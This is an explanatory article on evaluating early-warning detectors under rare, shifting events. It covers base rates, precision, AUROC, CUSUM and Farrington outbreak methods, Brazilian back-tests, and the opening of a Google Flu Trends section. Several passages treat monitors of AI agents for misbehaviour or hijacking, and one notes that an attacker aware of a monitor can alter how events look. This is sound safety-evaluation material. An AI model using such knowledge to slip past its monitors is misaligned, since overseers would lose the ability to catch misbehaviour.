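# Evaluating AI early-warning systems when the events they flag are rare and shifting

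## How a warning system is scored when true events are rare

An early-warning system turns a stream of data into alerts that should reach someone early enough to act on them. It might use emergency-room visits to detect an outbreak, a patient's blood pressure to detect sepsis, or a computer network's log to detect a break-in. *Early warning system* (2017), from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines such a system as having four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and the preparedness of the people who receive it. A failure in any one of them can make the whole system fail. Detection is probably the easiest of the four to score, but even its scores can be badly misleading when true events are rare.

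AI has two roles in early-warning systems. It can warn people about events in the world, as when software scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or scans news reports for signs of an epidemic. It can also be the subject of the warnings, as with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running software tools, often with little supervision. A monitor is an automated system that reads a model's outputs or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour. It often works from the transcript, the full record of one session with its prompts, reasoning, actions and results. Sepsis alerts and agent monitors are engineered very differently, but the same arithmetic determines whether people can use their alerts.

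### Counting alerts and events

Take a monitor that reads a million AI sessions, of which 100 contain real misbehaviour. It catches 90 of those 100. It also flags 1% of the harmless sessions by mistake. Every session then falls into one of four cells:

| | True event | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 (false negatives) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,911 |
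| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are true events, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of true events that raise an alert, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 1%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 99%. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of alerts that are true. It is calculated across the top row of the table rather than down a column, and here it is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

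That figure surprises people, because a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity sounds good. Bayes' rule shows where it comes from. The rule turns the probability of an alert given an event into the probability of an event given an alert. True alerts make up a share of all sessions equal to prevalence times sensitivity. False alerts make up a share equal to one minus prevalence, times the false-positive rate. Precision is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

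precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

The calculation is easier in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a session is a true event are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by the positive likelihood ratio, which *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines as sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 90, so the odds after an alert are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. The alert is very informative, but a true event is still unlikely because the initial odds were so low.

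Higher sensitivity barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 events would add ten true alerts to the 9,999 false ones, raising precision to only 0.99%. If the monitor still catches 90 events, half its alerts will be true only when false alerts fall to 90. That requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, about 111 times lower than the original 1%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusive records at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the share of real alarms depends far more on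 the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Precision also determines how much work each discovery takes. The alert burden is the number of alerts that people must investigate in a given time, and in the million-session example it is 10,089. At ten minutes an alert, that is nearly 1,700 hours of reading to find 90 events. A system with low precision may still be worth using, because missing an event may do far more harm than checking a false alert. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, writing for a working group of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), accepted low precision for bioterrorism detection in *Framework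 for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. They wrote that precision will stay near zero for as long as an attack remains extremely unlikely, and that some signals with other causes are a necessary part of the job.

### Why the usual scores look excellent

Published evaluations often measure precision on test sets in which events are common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors of failed agent runs on 165 runs, 144 of them failures, and found precision between 0.97 and 0.99. By the paper's calculation, its combined detector, with a sensitivity of 63.2% and a false-positive rate of 10%, would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations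 and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

The realistic prevalence is open to dispute. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, compares a language-model judge (95.4% sensitivity, 5.6% false-positive rate) with a set of fixed patterns (86% sensitivity, 78% false-positive rate). In the test set, where 8.1% of runs are rogue, the judge has a precision of 0.60 and the patterns 0.089. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate. That may be true for some deployments, but if one run in 10,000 were rogue, the judge's precision would be 0.0017.

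Prevalence can change which detector looks best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors of AI-generated images with a single competing detector. The ensemble looks better in the paper's main results, but its false-positive rate is 9.4 times that of the single detector. At 1% prevalence, the ensemble's precision is 0.13, compared with 0.57 for the single detector.

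Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, hides the problem almost completely. The monitor in the million-session example is right 98.999% of the time, while one that never raised an alert would be right 99.99% of the time. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 samples. When the number of positive samples falls from 10 to 5 and the error rates stay the same, accuracy stays at 0.6 but precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33.

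*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes two examples from laboratory medicine. In the first, a robot sorted blood tubes with 99.98% accuracy in a test of 1,000 tubes in which the testers had staged the errors. This is weak evidence of how it would perform in a working laboratory, where errors are far rarer. In the second, a system detected blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. Its estimated precision in a simulated low-prevalence setting ranged from 0.01 to 0.67, depending on the score set as the threshold for an alert.

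The other common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector scores a random true event above a random harmless case, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC does not depend on prevalence because neither rate on the curve does.

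When true events are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC and still rank many harmless sessions above the real events. Suppose that each of 100 true events scores higher than exactly 99% of 999,900 harmless sessions. The AUROC is 0.99, but the other 9,999 harmless sessions score higher than every true event, so an investigator working down the list from the top would read all of them before reaching a real one. Measured cases are less extreme but show the same problem. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

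Many researchers therefore prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) shows a simulated rare-event problem in which AUROC is 0.95 while average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, is 0.32. But *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is generally the better measure when events are rare.

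AUROC and AUPRC can both be calculated from an average of false-positive rates, taken at thresholds set to the scores of the true events. AUROC weights these rates equally. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of all cases that the system would flag at that threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more. This makes AUPRC suitable for an office that only has time for the highest-scoring alerts, but a poor fit for a user whose worst outcome is missing a true event with a low score.

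Using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) can also favour one group over another. In simulations of two groups with 5% and 1% prevalence, improving a model by AUPRC mostly improved it for the 5% group, and in one set-up made it worse for the 1% group.

That dispute is largely about how to choose between models before anyone knows where they will run. Once the setting and threshold are known, a system's user needs its sensitivity and false-positive rate at that threshold, and its precision at a stated prevalence. Neither area provides these. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict an agent's misbehaviour, reports precision at an assumed base rate and includes that rate in the measure's name.

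### When the alert comes

None of these rates reflects when an alert arrives, so one that comes an hour after a nurse has started treatment still counts as a true positive. Timeliness is how soon an alert comes, measured from the start of the event or against when people would have noticed it anyway. For outbreaks, Buehler and colleagues measure it from exposure to the start of a public health response, with milestones in between. A faster algorithm shortens only one part of that interval. Before it runs, people fall ill, some of them visit a pharmacy or clinic, someone records the visit, and the record travels to the health department. After it runs, staff still have to decide whether to investigate.

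The simplest measure is the average delay between the start of an event and the first alert. *Automated real time constant-specificity surveillance for disease outbreaks* uses this measure and leaves missed outbreaks out of the average because they have no first alert. A system that caught only the most obvious outbreaks could therefore look very fast, so the average delay means little unless sensitivity is also reported.

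Some measures combine sensitivity with timeliness. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* defines "timely sensitivity" as the share of outbreaks that a system detects within two weeks before or after their official start. *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance* also measures the fraction of an outbreak's cases that had already occurred at the first alarm, which is closer to what a health department wants to know. The same paper separates sensitivity per day from sensitivity per outbreak. If a system raises an alarm on only one day of a ten-day outbreak, its sensitivity is 10% per day but 100% per outbreak, so readers can't interpret a sensitivity figure without knowing which unit it uses.

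How much weight timeliness deserves depends on what other detection systems are in place. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* suggests that timeliness may matter most where other systems already find outbreaks reliably, and that precision matters particularly where outbreaks are infrequent. No algorithm in that comparison did best on every measure. Timeliness can be a more serious issue for monitors of AI agents. Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions that had already finished, so their sensitivity measures how many hijacked agents were identified afterwards, not how much harm was prevented. Lowering the threshold usually brings earlier alerts but also more false ones.

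### Three kinds of change

All these scores describe the past. Nonstationarity is change over time in the events, in the background, or in the link between signals and events, and different changes damage different measures. With the threshold held fixed, the effects are these:

| What changes | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUROC | Precision | Alert burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Almost the same if events are rare |
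| The background of harmless cases | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| What the event looks like | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes | Almost the same if events are rare |

If misbehaviour becomes ten times as common in the million-session example and nothing else changes, the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 events and false alerts stay just under 10,000. Precision rises from 0.9% to 8.3%, although the monitor is no better. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, also shift with prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found across 30 medical imaging tasks that a change in prevalence can make a model's stated probabilities wrong and its old threshold a poor choice.

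The top row of the table is idealised, because prevalence seldom changes alone. Where a disease is more common, patients are often further along in it and easier to tell from healthy people. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the spectrum effect. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study that compares infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. At the same 10% prevalence, the chance that a positive result is correct is 78% with the hospital figures and 50% with the general-population figures. Putting a new prevalence into Bayes' rule therefore corrects only part of the error. A test set full of blatant, staged misbehaviour would presumably overstate an AI monitor's accuracy in the same way.

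The background changes when harmless cases start to look different, for example because a hospital admits a new kind of patient or a company gives its agents new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured how much the mix of harmless cases matters. One of their detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions built to look suspicious. With the same attacks at a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were built to look suspicious.

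Events can also change in appearance. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which might have been labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. An attacker who learns what a monitor detects can deliberately cause such a change.

A drop in sensitivity is the hardest kind of change to notice from inside the system. If the false-positive rate in the million-session example doubles to 2%, the number of alerts rises from 10,089 to 20,088, and staff will notice within the day. If sensitivity instead halves to 45%, the monitor misses more events than it catches, but the number of alerts falls only to 10,044. Precision drops to about 0.45% in both cases, but nobody would see the second failure in the daily count of alerts.

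Checking for change requires true labels, which are usually scarce. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that even a test for a shift in prevalence requires labels from both before and after deployment, though it needs fewer than a test for a changed link between signals and outcomes. Once operators know the new prevalence, they can adjust the threshold without retraining the model.

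### The reference standard

Filling in the two-by-two table requires knowing which cases were true events. That knowledge comes from a reference standard, the independent evidence used to decide whether an event happened, such as a laboratory culture, the record of an outbreak investigation, or an expert's close reading of a transcript. Medical researchers speak of a "gold standard", but in practice they compare a new test with the best one currently available, as *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* explains. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* points out that most studies cannot establish the patient's true condition with certainty, so they can only measure how well the test and the reference agree.

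When events are rare, even a low error rate in the reference labels can badly distort a monitor's score. Suppose reviewers read all million sessions, find all 100 real events, and wrongly mark one harmless session in a thousand as an event. Their labels would include about 1,000 false events, and a flawless monitor would appear to miss ten events out of eleven. Reviewers of AI behaviour do disagree with one another. The human annotators for *PreAct-Bench*, who rated on a scale from 0 to 5, reached an average agreement score of 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

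More often the reference is missing because nobody examines the cases that raised no alert. If staff investigate only the 10,089 alerts, they confirm 90 events and never learn of the other ten. Calculated from those cases, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity zero, because every session they checked had raised an alert. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this partial verification bias, which generally overstates sensitivity and understates specificity. Randomly checking unflagged sessions corrects the bias slowly, because only about one in 99,000 contains a missed event.

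A detector may also find a real event that nobody else noticed. *Automated, Laboratory-based System Using the Internet for Disease Outbreak Detection, the Netherlands* describes a system for a country that kept no records of investigated outbreaks. In a back-test (a run on past data), any signal that no one had picked up by other means would count as a false positive, though many such signals may have been genuine. Finding more of the outbreaks that people had overlooked would therefore lower the system's score.

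Even after a full investigation, confirming an outbreak is a judgment, according to Buehler and colleagues. It depends among other things on how severe the disease is, how worried the health department is at the time and what resources it has. The same cluster of cases might count as an outbreak one year and not the next, so the reference standard can drift. They suggest estimating the number of missed outbreaks from two independent sources, since the overlap between the two lists gives an idea of how many events appear on neither. Evaluators can also add artificial outbreaks, or seeded events, to real historical data, so that they know which events the system should detect. Buehler and colleagues warn that such simulations cannot fully reproduce the variety and unpredictability of real events.

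## Statistical outbreak detectors in public health

In the early 2000s, fear of bioterrorism and the spread of electronic records led US health departments to build a new kind of outbreak detector. It searched for signs that appear before a laboratory confirms a diagnosis, such as coughs and fevers in emergency rooms, pharmacy purchases and school absences. Epidemiologists call this syndromic surveillance. When Buehler and colleagues wrote their framework for evaluating these systems in 2004, nobody had established that the systems were useful for early detection, and false alarms were already costing health departments money.

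### The 2004 framework

An evaluation under the framework starts with the system's purpose, including the kind and size of outbreak it should detect. Where an attack is very unlikely, the main purpose may be to reassure officials that nothing is happening. Buehler and colleagues consider that reassurance credible only if the system has already shown that it can detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials want to rule out. Evaluators then report on these attributes:

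| Attribute | What evaluators report |
|---|---|
| Timeliness | Time from exposure to public health action, with the steps in between |
| Validity | Sensitivity, precision and negative predictive value (the chance that no outbreak is under way when there is no alert) |
| Data quality | How complete the records are and how well they represent the population |
| Usefulness | Outbreaks found, the part each detection method played, and the action that followed |
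| Flexibility | How easily staff can add data sources or change case definitions and thresholds |
| Acceptability | How willing hospitals and other data providers are to take part |
| Portability | How well the system would work somewhere else |
| Stability | Outages, staff turnover and resilience to changes such as new diagnostic codes |
| Costs | Running costs, the cost of investigating false alarms, and the cost of missed or late outbreaks |

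The framework sets no target for sensitivity or precision, because the perceived threat and the staff available to investigate both change over time. It recommends routinely logging how many alerts occur at a stated threshold, what staff did about them, and how every recognised outbreak in the area was discovered, including those the system missed. Deliberate attacks are too rare to provide a track record, so Buehler and colleagues suggest using seasonal influenza, norovirus and food-borne outbreaks instead.

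### From a daily count to an alert

Most outbreak detectors estimate how many cases to expect for the current day or week and raise an alert when the actual count is too far above that. One of the simplest is the C1 method in the CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts and raises an alert when today's count exceeds the mean by a set number of standard deviations.

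C1 needs only a week of history, but an outbreak soon becomes part of its baseline. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, ran it on weekly German counts of *Salmonella* Newport. C1 raised alerts during a 2011 outbreak that came from sprouts, but just afterwards the alert limit was so high that it would have missed a smaller outbreak. C2 leaves a two-day gap between the baseline and today, and C3 combines the C2 scores of three successive days.

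C1 judges each day separately, so it can miss a small rise that lasts for weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a tool from industrial quality control that adds up the evidence from day to day. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, gives the formula for detecting increases, which is equivalent to:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k)

Here z is today's count minus the usual mean, divided by the usual standard deviation. The sum rises only when z exceeds the allowance, k. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a quiet month does not offset a later outbreak. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, h.

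Suppose a clinic usually sees 10 asthma patients a day, with a standard deviation of 4, and that k is 0.5 and h is 4. A day with 14 patients is one standard deviation above the mean and adds 0.5 to the sum. If 14 patients came every day, the sum would pass h on the ninth day. If 18 came every day, it would pass h on the third.

Users normally set k to half the size of the rise they most want to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this gives the shortest average delay in detecting that rise among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. That time is called the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real rise, but raising h lengthens it in both cases.

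For independent, normally distributed daily counts, with k at 0.5 and a lasting rise of one standard deviation, the trade-off is roughly this:

| Limit h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

Raising the limit h by one delays detection by two days and nearly triples the time between false alarms. During the outbreak the sum rises by an average of 0.5 a day, so it takes two more days to climb one more unit. In quiet times the sum tends to fall, and only an unlikely run of high counts can raise it to h. Each unit added to h makes such a run just over a third as likely.

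A test that judges each day separately takes much longer to detect small rises. If it also gives a false alarm every 335 days on average, its threshold is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, and it takes an average of 25 days to detect the same rise. It is faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations, with a 60% chance of an alert on the first day, compared with about 7% for a CUSUM that starts from zero with h at 4. The better choice therefore depends on how the outbreak will grow, which nobody knows in advance.

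### The Farrington method

Those calculations assume a constant, known mean, but real disease counts change with the seasons, drift over the years and include past outbreaks. Farrington and colleagues published a regression method in 1996 that allows for all three. By 2014 it was the method of choice at European public health institutes, according to Salmon and colleagues.

The original method evaluates the current week using a baseline of comparable past weeks. A common setting takes the same week in each of the previous five years, plus the three weeks on either side, which gives 5 × 7 = 35 baseline weeks. Because these weeks all come from the same time of year, the regression needs no separate seasonal term.

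The method then fits a regression in which the logarithm of the expected count follows a straight line over time. In a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, the variance equals the mean. Disease counts usually vary more than that, partly because cases cluster, and statisticians call the excess overdispersion. The regression sets the variance to φ times the mean and estimates φ from the data, with a minimum of 1.

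An old outbreak in the baseline would raise the expected count and could hide a new outbreak. Removing old outbreaks by hand is impractical, so the method gives very small weights to baseline weeks that lie far above the fitted line and fits the line again. In *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, Zareie, Poorolajal and colleagues (2023) point out that this reduces the effect of past outbreaks without eliminating it, and that more of the effect remains when the baseline contains more outbreaks.

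The last step is the threshold. Small counts have a lopsided distribution, so the method raises them to the power 2/3, which makes the distribution more symmetrical, and converts the result back into cases:

U = μ × (1 + ⅔ × z × √(τ/μ))^(3/2)

In this formula, U is the upper limit, μ is the expected count for the current week, z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the chosen error rate, and τ is the overdispersion parameter φ plus a term for the uncertainty in μ. Suppose that μ is known to be exactly 20 and z is 2.58, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5% of the time. The limit is 32.6 cases if there is no overdispersion (φ = 1) and 38.4 if φ is 2, so a week with 36 cases would raise an alert only if φ is 1.

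In 2013, Noufaily and colleagues published an improved version, often called Farrington Flexible. It uses many more weeks from the baseline years and adds a seasonal term with ten levels. It also reduces the weight of a past week only if that week's residual, a standardised measure of its distance from the fitted line, is above 2.58. They aimed to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity. Both versions judge one week at a time, as C1 does, and need years of reasonably stable data.

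### Many series at once

A 1% daily alert rate sounds low, since a single data series would produce fewer than four false alerts a year. But health departments split their counts by disease, region and age group, and run a detector on every series:

| Series monitored | False alerts per day | False alerts per year | Chance of at least one on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 365 | 63% |
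| 300 | 3 | 1,095 | 95% |
| 12,000 | 120 | 43,800 | Nearly 100% |

The last column assumes the series are independent. In practice, one patient may appear in a local, a regional and a national count, so false alerts tend to cluster, but their average number stays the same.

*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* reports that Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, analysed over 12,000 series a day. Limiting false alerts to one a day across all of them would require a false-positive rate of about 0.008% for each series. For normally distributed counts, that means raising the threshold from 2.3 to 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, which would miss many smaller outbreaks.

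Agencies therefore sort the alerts after they arrive. In England, staff assessed the risk behind each statistical alarm and acted on only a minority. Standard methods also give thousands of outliers the same top score, while experts have time for only a few. *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams* (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that ranks the tied outliers. Experts who had used it since April 2023 reported finding outliers worth investigating 9.1 times faster. This figure does not measure how many real outbreaks lie further down the list.

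### Testing detectors with seeded outbreaks

Researchers often test detectors on seeded outbreaks, which they add to the data themselves, because real outbreaks are often too few, and their start dates too uncertain, for a fair comparison. They choose an outbreak's size, length and shape, add the extra cases to the daily counts, and record whether the detector raises an alert and on which day. Then they move the outbreak to another date and repeat the test. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 63 evaluations, of which 73% used only real outbreak data, 17% only artificial data and 10% both.

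In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (2007), Jackson, Baer and colleagues added artificial outbreaks to real records from nine emergency departments in King County, which includes Seattle. They used four series of daily visit counts, with averages of 60, 35, 10 and 2. The artificial outbreaks had 5 to 50 extra cases, lasted 1 to 32 days, and followed the shapes of five historical outbreaks, which made 310 different versions. Each version started on 183 different dates in each series, for a total of 226,920 tests.

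Jackson and colleagues compared six algorithms: C1, C2, C3, two moving averages weighted toward recent days, and a regression with terms for weekday, month, holidays and trend. They set every threshold to produce one alert per 100 days on the unseeded data. They called this an alert rate rather than a false-positive rate because the real records certainly contained influenza epidemics and probably other, unidentified outbreaks.

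At that rate the regression detected 54% of the seeded outbreaks, and the other algorithms between 34% and 45%. The regression may have done better because it included weekday terms, and all four series had strong weekly patterns. Its sensitivity fell from 85% in the series with 2 visits a day to 28% in the series with 60. In the series that averaged 35 visits for flu-like illness, it detected a one-day surge of 35 extra cases 84% of the time, but one of 20 only 46% of the time. Jackson and colleagues observe that the surges the algorithms caught reliably are ones that an alert doctor, or an epidemiologist looking at a graph, would probably notice anyway.

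Some of the detections were due to chance. In the busiest series, the regression detected between 19% and 28% of outbreaks in which five extra cases were spread over 32 days. At a rate of one alert per 100 days, about 28% of 32-day windows would contain at least one alert even with no outbreak. Sensitivity to long outbreaks therefore means little unless it is compared with the detection rate expected by chance.

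Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, simulated the background as well as the outbreaks. They generated weekly counts for 42 scenarios with different trends, seasons and levels of overdispersion, added past outbreaks to the baselines, and placed one new outbreak in the final 49 weeks. They ran 21 algorithms on 210,000 of these series. A selection of the results shows the range:

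| Method | False-positive rate per week | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal regression (negative binomial) | 0.7% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 56.9% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 57.1% | 25.1% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| CUSUM with regression baseline | 44.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% | 9.9% |

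No method combined a high detection rate with few false alarms, and Bédubourg and Le Strat concluded that none could provide reliable monitoring for a large surveillance system. The improved Farrington method raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the original, but it also detected fewer outbreaks in this test. The precision figures come from data in which 6.2% of weeks were outbreak weeks. If outbreak weeks were a tenth as common, the improved Farrington method's precision would fall from 58% to about 11%.

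The CUSUM result is weak evidence about the method in general. Bédubourg and Le Strat ran CUSUM with the software's default settings, k at 1.04 and h at 2.26. On independent, normally distributed counts with a known mean, those settings would give a false alarm only about once in 500 weeks. The 44% false-positive rate therefore suggests that the chart's assumptions, or the way the software applied them, did not suit the simulated series. Bédubourg and Le Strat warn that all their results depend on the settings and software version.

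*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (2019) also simulated both background and outbreaks, using 16 scenarios modelled on the English data. The main comparison was between Farrington Flexible and RAMMIE, a regression method that Public Health England had designed for daily counts. Farrington Flexible had the highest sensitivity per day but was the least likely to detect an outbreak at all, particularly a small one. Among the methods with a specificity above 90%, RAMMIE detected the most outbreaks and typically detected them two to three days earlier.

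The paper attributes the difference to smoothing. Farrington Flexible is a weekly method, so the researchers ran it on seven-day totals, which dilute the first days of an outbreak but keep the alerts going once they start. RAMMIE warned earlier but also raised more false alerts, with an average false-positive rate of 4.7% a day, compared with 1.9% for Farrington Flexible. Across 12,000 series, those rates would produce 564 and 228 false alerts a day, respectively.

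### Real records from Brazil

Two Brazilian studies back-tested EARS on real primary-care records, comparing its alerts with actual increases in disease. Both used EARS because the pandemic had disrupted the long baselines that a method like Farrington's requires.

Cerqueira-Silva, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Early warning system using primary health care data in the post-COVID-19 pandemic*, counted visits for flu-like illness in Brazil's 510 regions. They compared alarms based on these counts with 119 anomalies between January and July 2023, which were periods of at least two weeks with unusually high hospital admissions for respiratory disease. Three versions of EARS and a fourth method each gave an alarm one to three weeks before 60% to 68% of the anomalies, but only 8.7% to 11.6% of the alarms matched an anomaly. The C2 version of EARS gave 1,185 alarms, of which 135 matched.

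Chance accounts for part of that early detection. C2's 1,185 alarms averaged about one per region every 13 weeks. If they had fallen at random, about a fifth of the anomalies would have had an alarm in the three weeks beforehand. C2's 68% is well above that, but visits and admissions both peaked around June, which would also have produced some matches.

A stricter threshold did not improve precision. When Cerqueira-Silva and colleagues lowered the nominal error rate from 5% to 1%, C2's alarms fell from 1,185 to 955, and about 11% of them still matched an anomaly. Early detection fell from 68% to 56%. If the false alarms had been random noise, the stricter threshold should have removed a larger share of them than of the true alarms. Many of the false alarms were probably real increases in visits that never led to more admissions. Cerqueira-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a wave of mild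 illness would count as a false alarm in their study, and add that EARS often gives alarms at ordinary seasonal peaks.

Precision was higher for dengue. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* (Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues, 2025) used visits for dengue-like illness in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities between October 2022 and March 2024. It defined an outbreak as more than 100 reported dengue cases per 100,000 people within eight weeks. With the study's preferred settings, C2 caught 76.6% of outbreaks with a precision of 36.5%. The data included more than 5,000 outbreaks. They were far more common than in the respiratory study, and that difference by itself raises precision.

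The share of outbreaks preceded by a warning depended on how an outbreak was defined. It was 48.5% when the threshold was 100 cases per 100,000 and 68.4% when it was 300 per 100,000. Case numbers take longer to reach the higher threshold, so a warning has more time to arrive first. A health department could therefore make the same detector appear more timely by raising the threshold.

In 2,076 municipalities, there were warnings but no outbreak at the lower level. Santos-Silva and colleagues see the wider spread of warnings as an advantage, because clinics may record illness in places where doctors seldom report dengue. That is plausible for some of these municipalities, but only 95 more municipalities recorded relevant visits than reported any dengue cases. The study had no laboratory tests or local investigations that could separate unreported outbreaks from false alarms.

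### Do seeded outbreaks resemble real ones?

Critics argue that simulations may test detectors under unrealistic conditions, and all three simulation studies made large simplifications. Jackson and colleagues stretched or compressed five historical outbreaks to fit the chosen lengths, and did not model how an infection leads to an emergency visit. Bédubourg and Le Strat gave every outbreak the same general shape and used only stable or rising long-term trends, which they concede make detection easier. In their study and the English one, outbreak size depended on how much the background count varied, which has little to do with how a disease spreads.

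How a study models outbreaks and counts detections may affect which detector performs best. Bédubourg and Le Strat suspect that the way they modelled outbreaks may partly explain the CUSUM methods' large advantage in weekly sensitivity. The advantage shrank when they counted whole outbreaks instead of weeks.

Defenders of simulation reply that real records seldom contain enough outbreaks with known dates, and may contain none of the kind that matters most. Watkins and colleagues note that artificial outbreaks allow large samples and let researchers vary one feature at a time. Bédubourg and Le Strat call their simulated data highly representative of real weekly surveillance. They base this claim on the variety of the simulated series, not on a comparison with how the detectors performed in real outbreaks.

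Jackson and colleagues added artificial outbreaks to real records, which answers part of the objection because the background keeps its real weekly patterns, holidays and recording errors. But the background may also contain real outbreaks that nobody has labelled.

A failure in such a test is probably stronger evidence than a success. If the best of six algorithms misses more than half of the one-day surges that raise visits by 57%, it is unlikely to do better when a real outbreak spreads the same cases over a week. An algorithm that detects most of the surges may still miss real outbreaks that don't look like the seeded ones.

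Watkins and colleagues recommend combining evaluation methods. Simulation allows controlled comparisons, running several detectors on the same real data shows how their alerts differ, and investigating alerts as they occur shows whether they matter to public health. They cite a study in which an infectious-disease physician and an epidemiologist investigated signals from a New York county's surveillance system. Such investigations take a lot of staff time. Sixteen years after that review, Abbood and Ghozzi wrote in *General Framework for Evaluating Outbreak Prediction, Detection, and Annotation Algorithms* (2022) that there was still no systematic strategy for evaluating outbreak algorithms in real-world use.

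## Google Flu Trends and the problem of a changing baseline

Google Flu Trends, which ran publicly from November 2008 to August 2015, estimated how much flu was circulating in the United States from people's Google searches. The CDC already published the percentage of visits to participating doctors that were for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat), but those figures took one to two weeks to appear. Google could produce an estimate in about a day. Researchers could later check every estimate against the official figure, which gave them an unusually complete record of errors for a warning system.

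### From search terms to doctor visits

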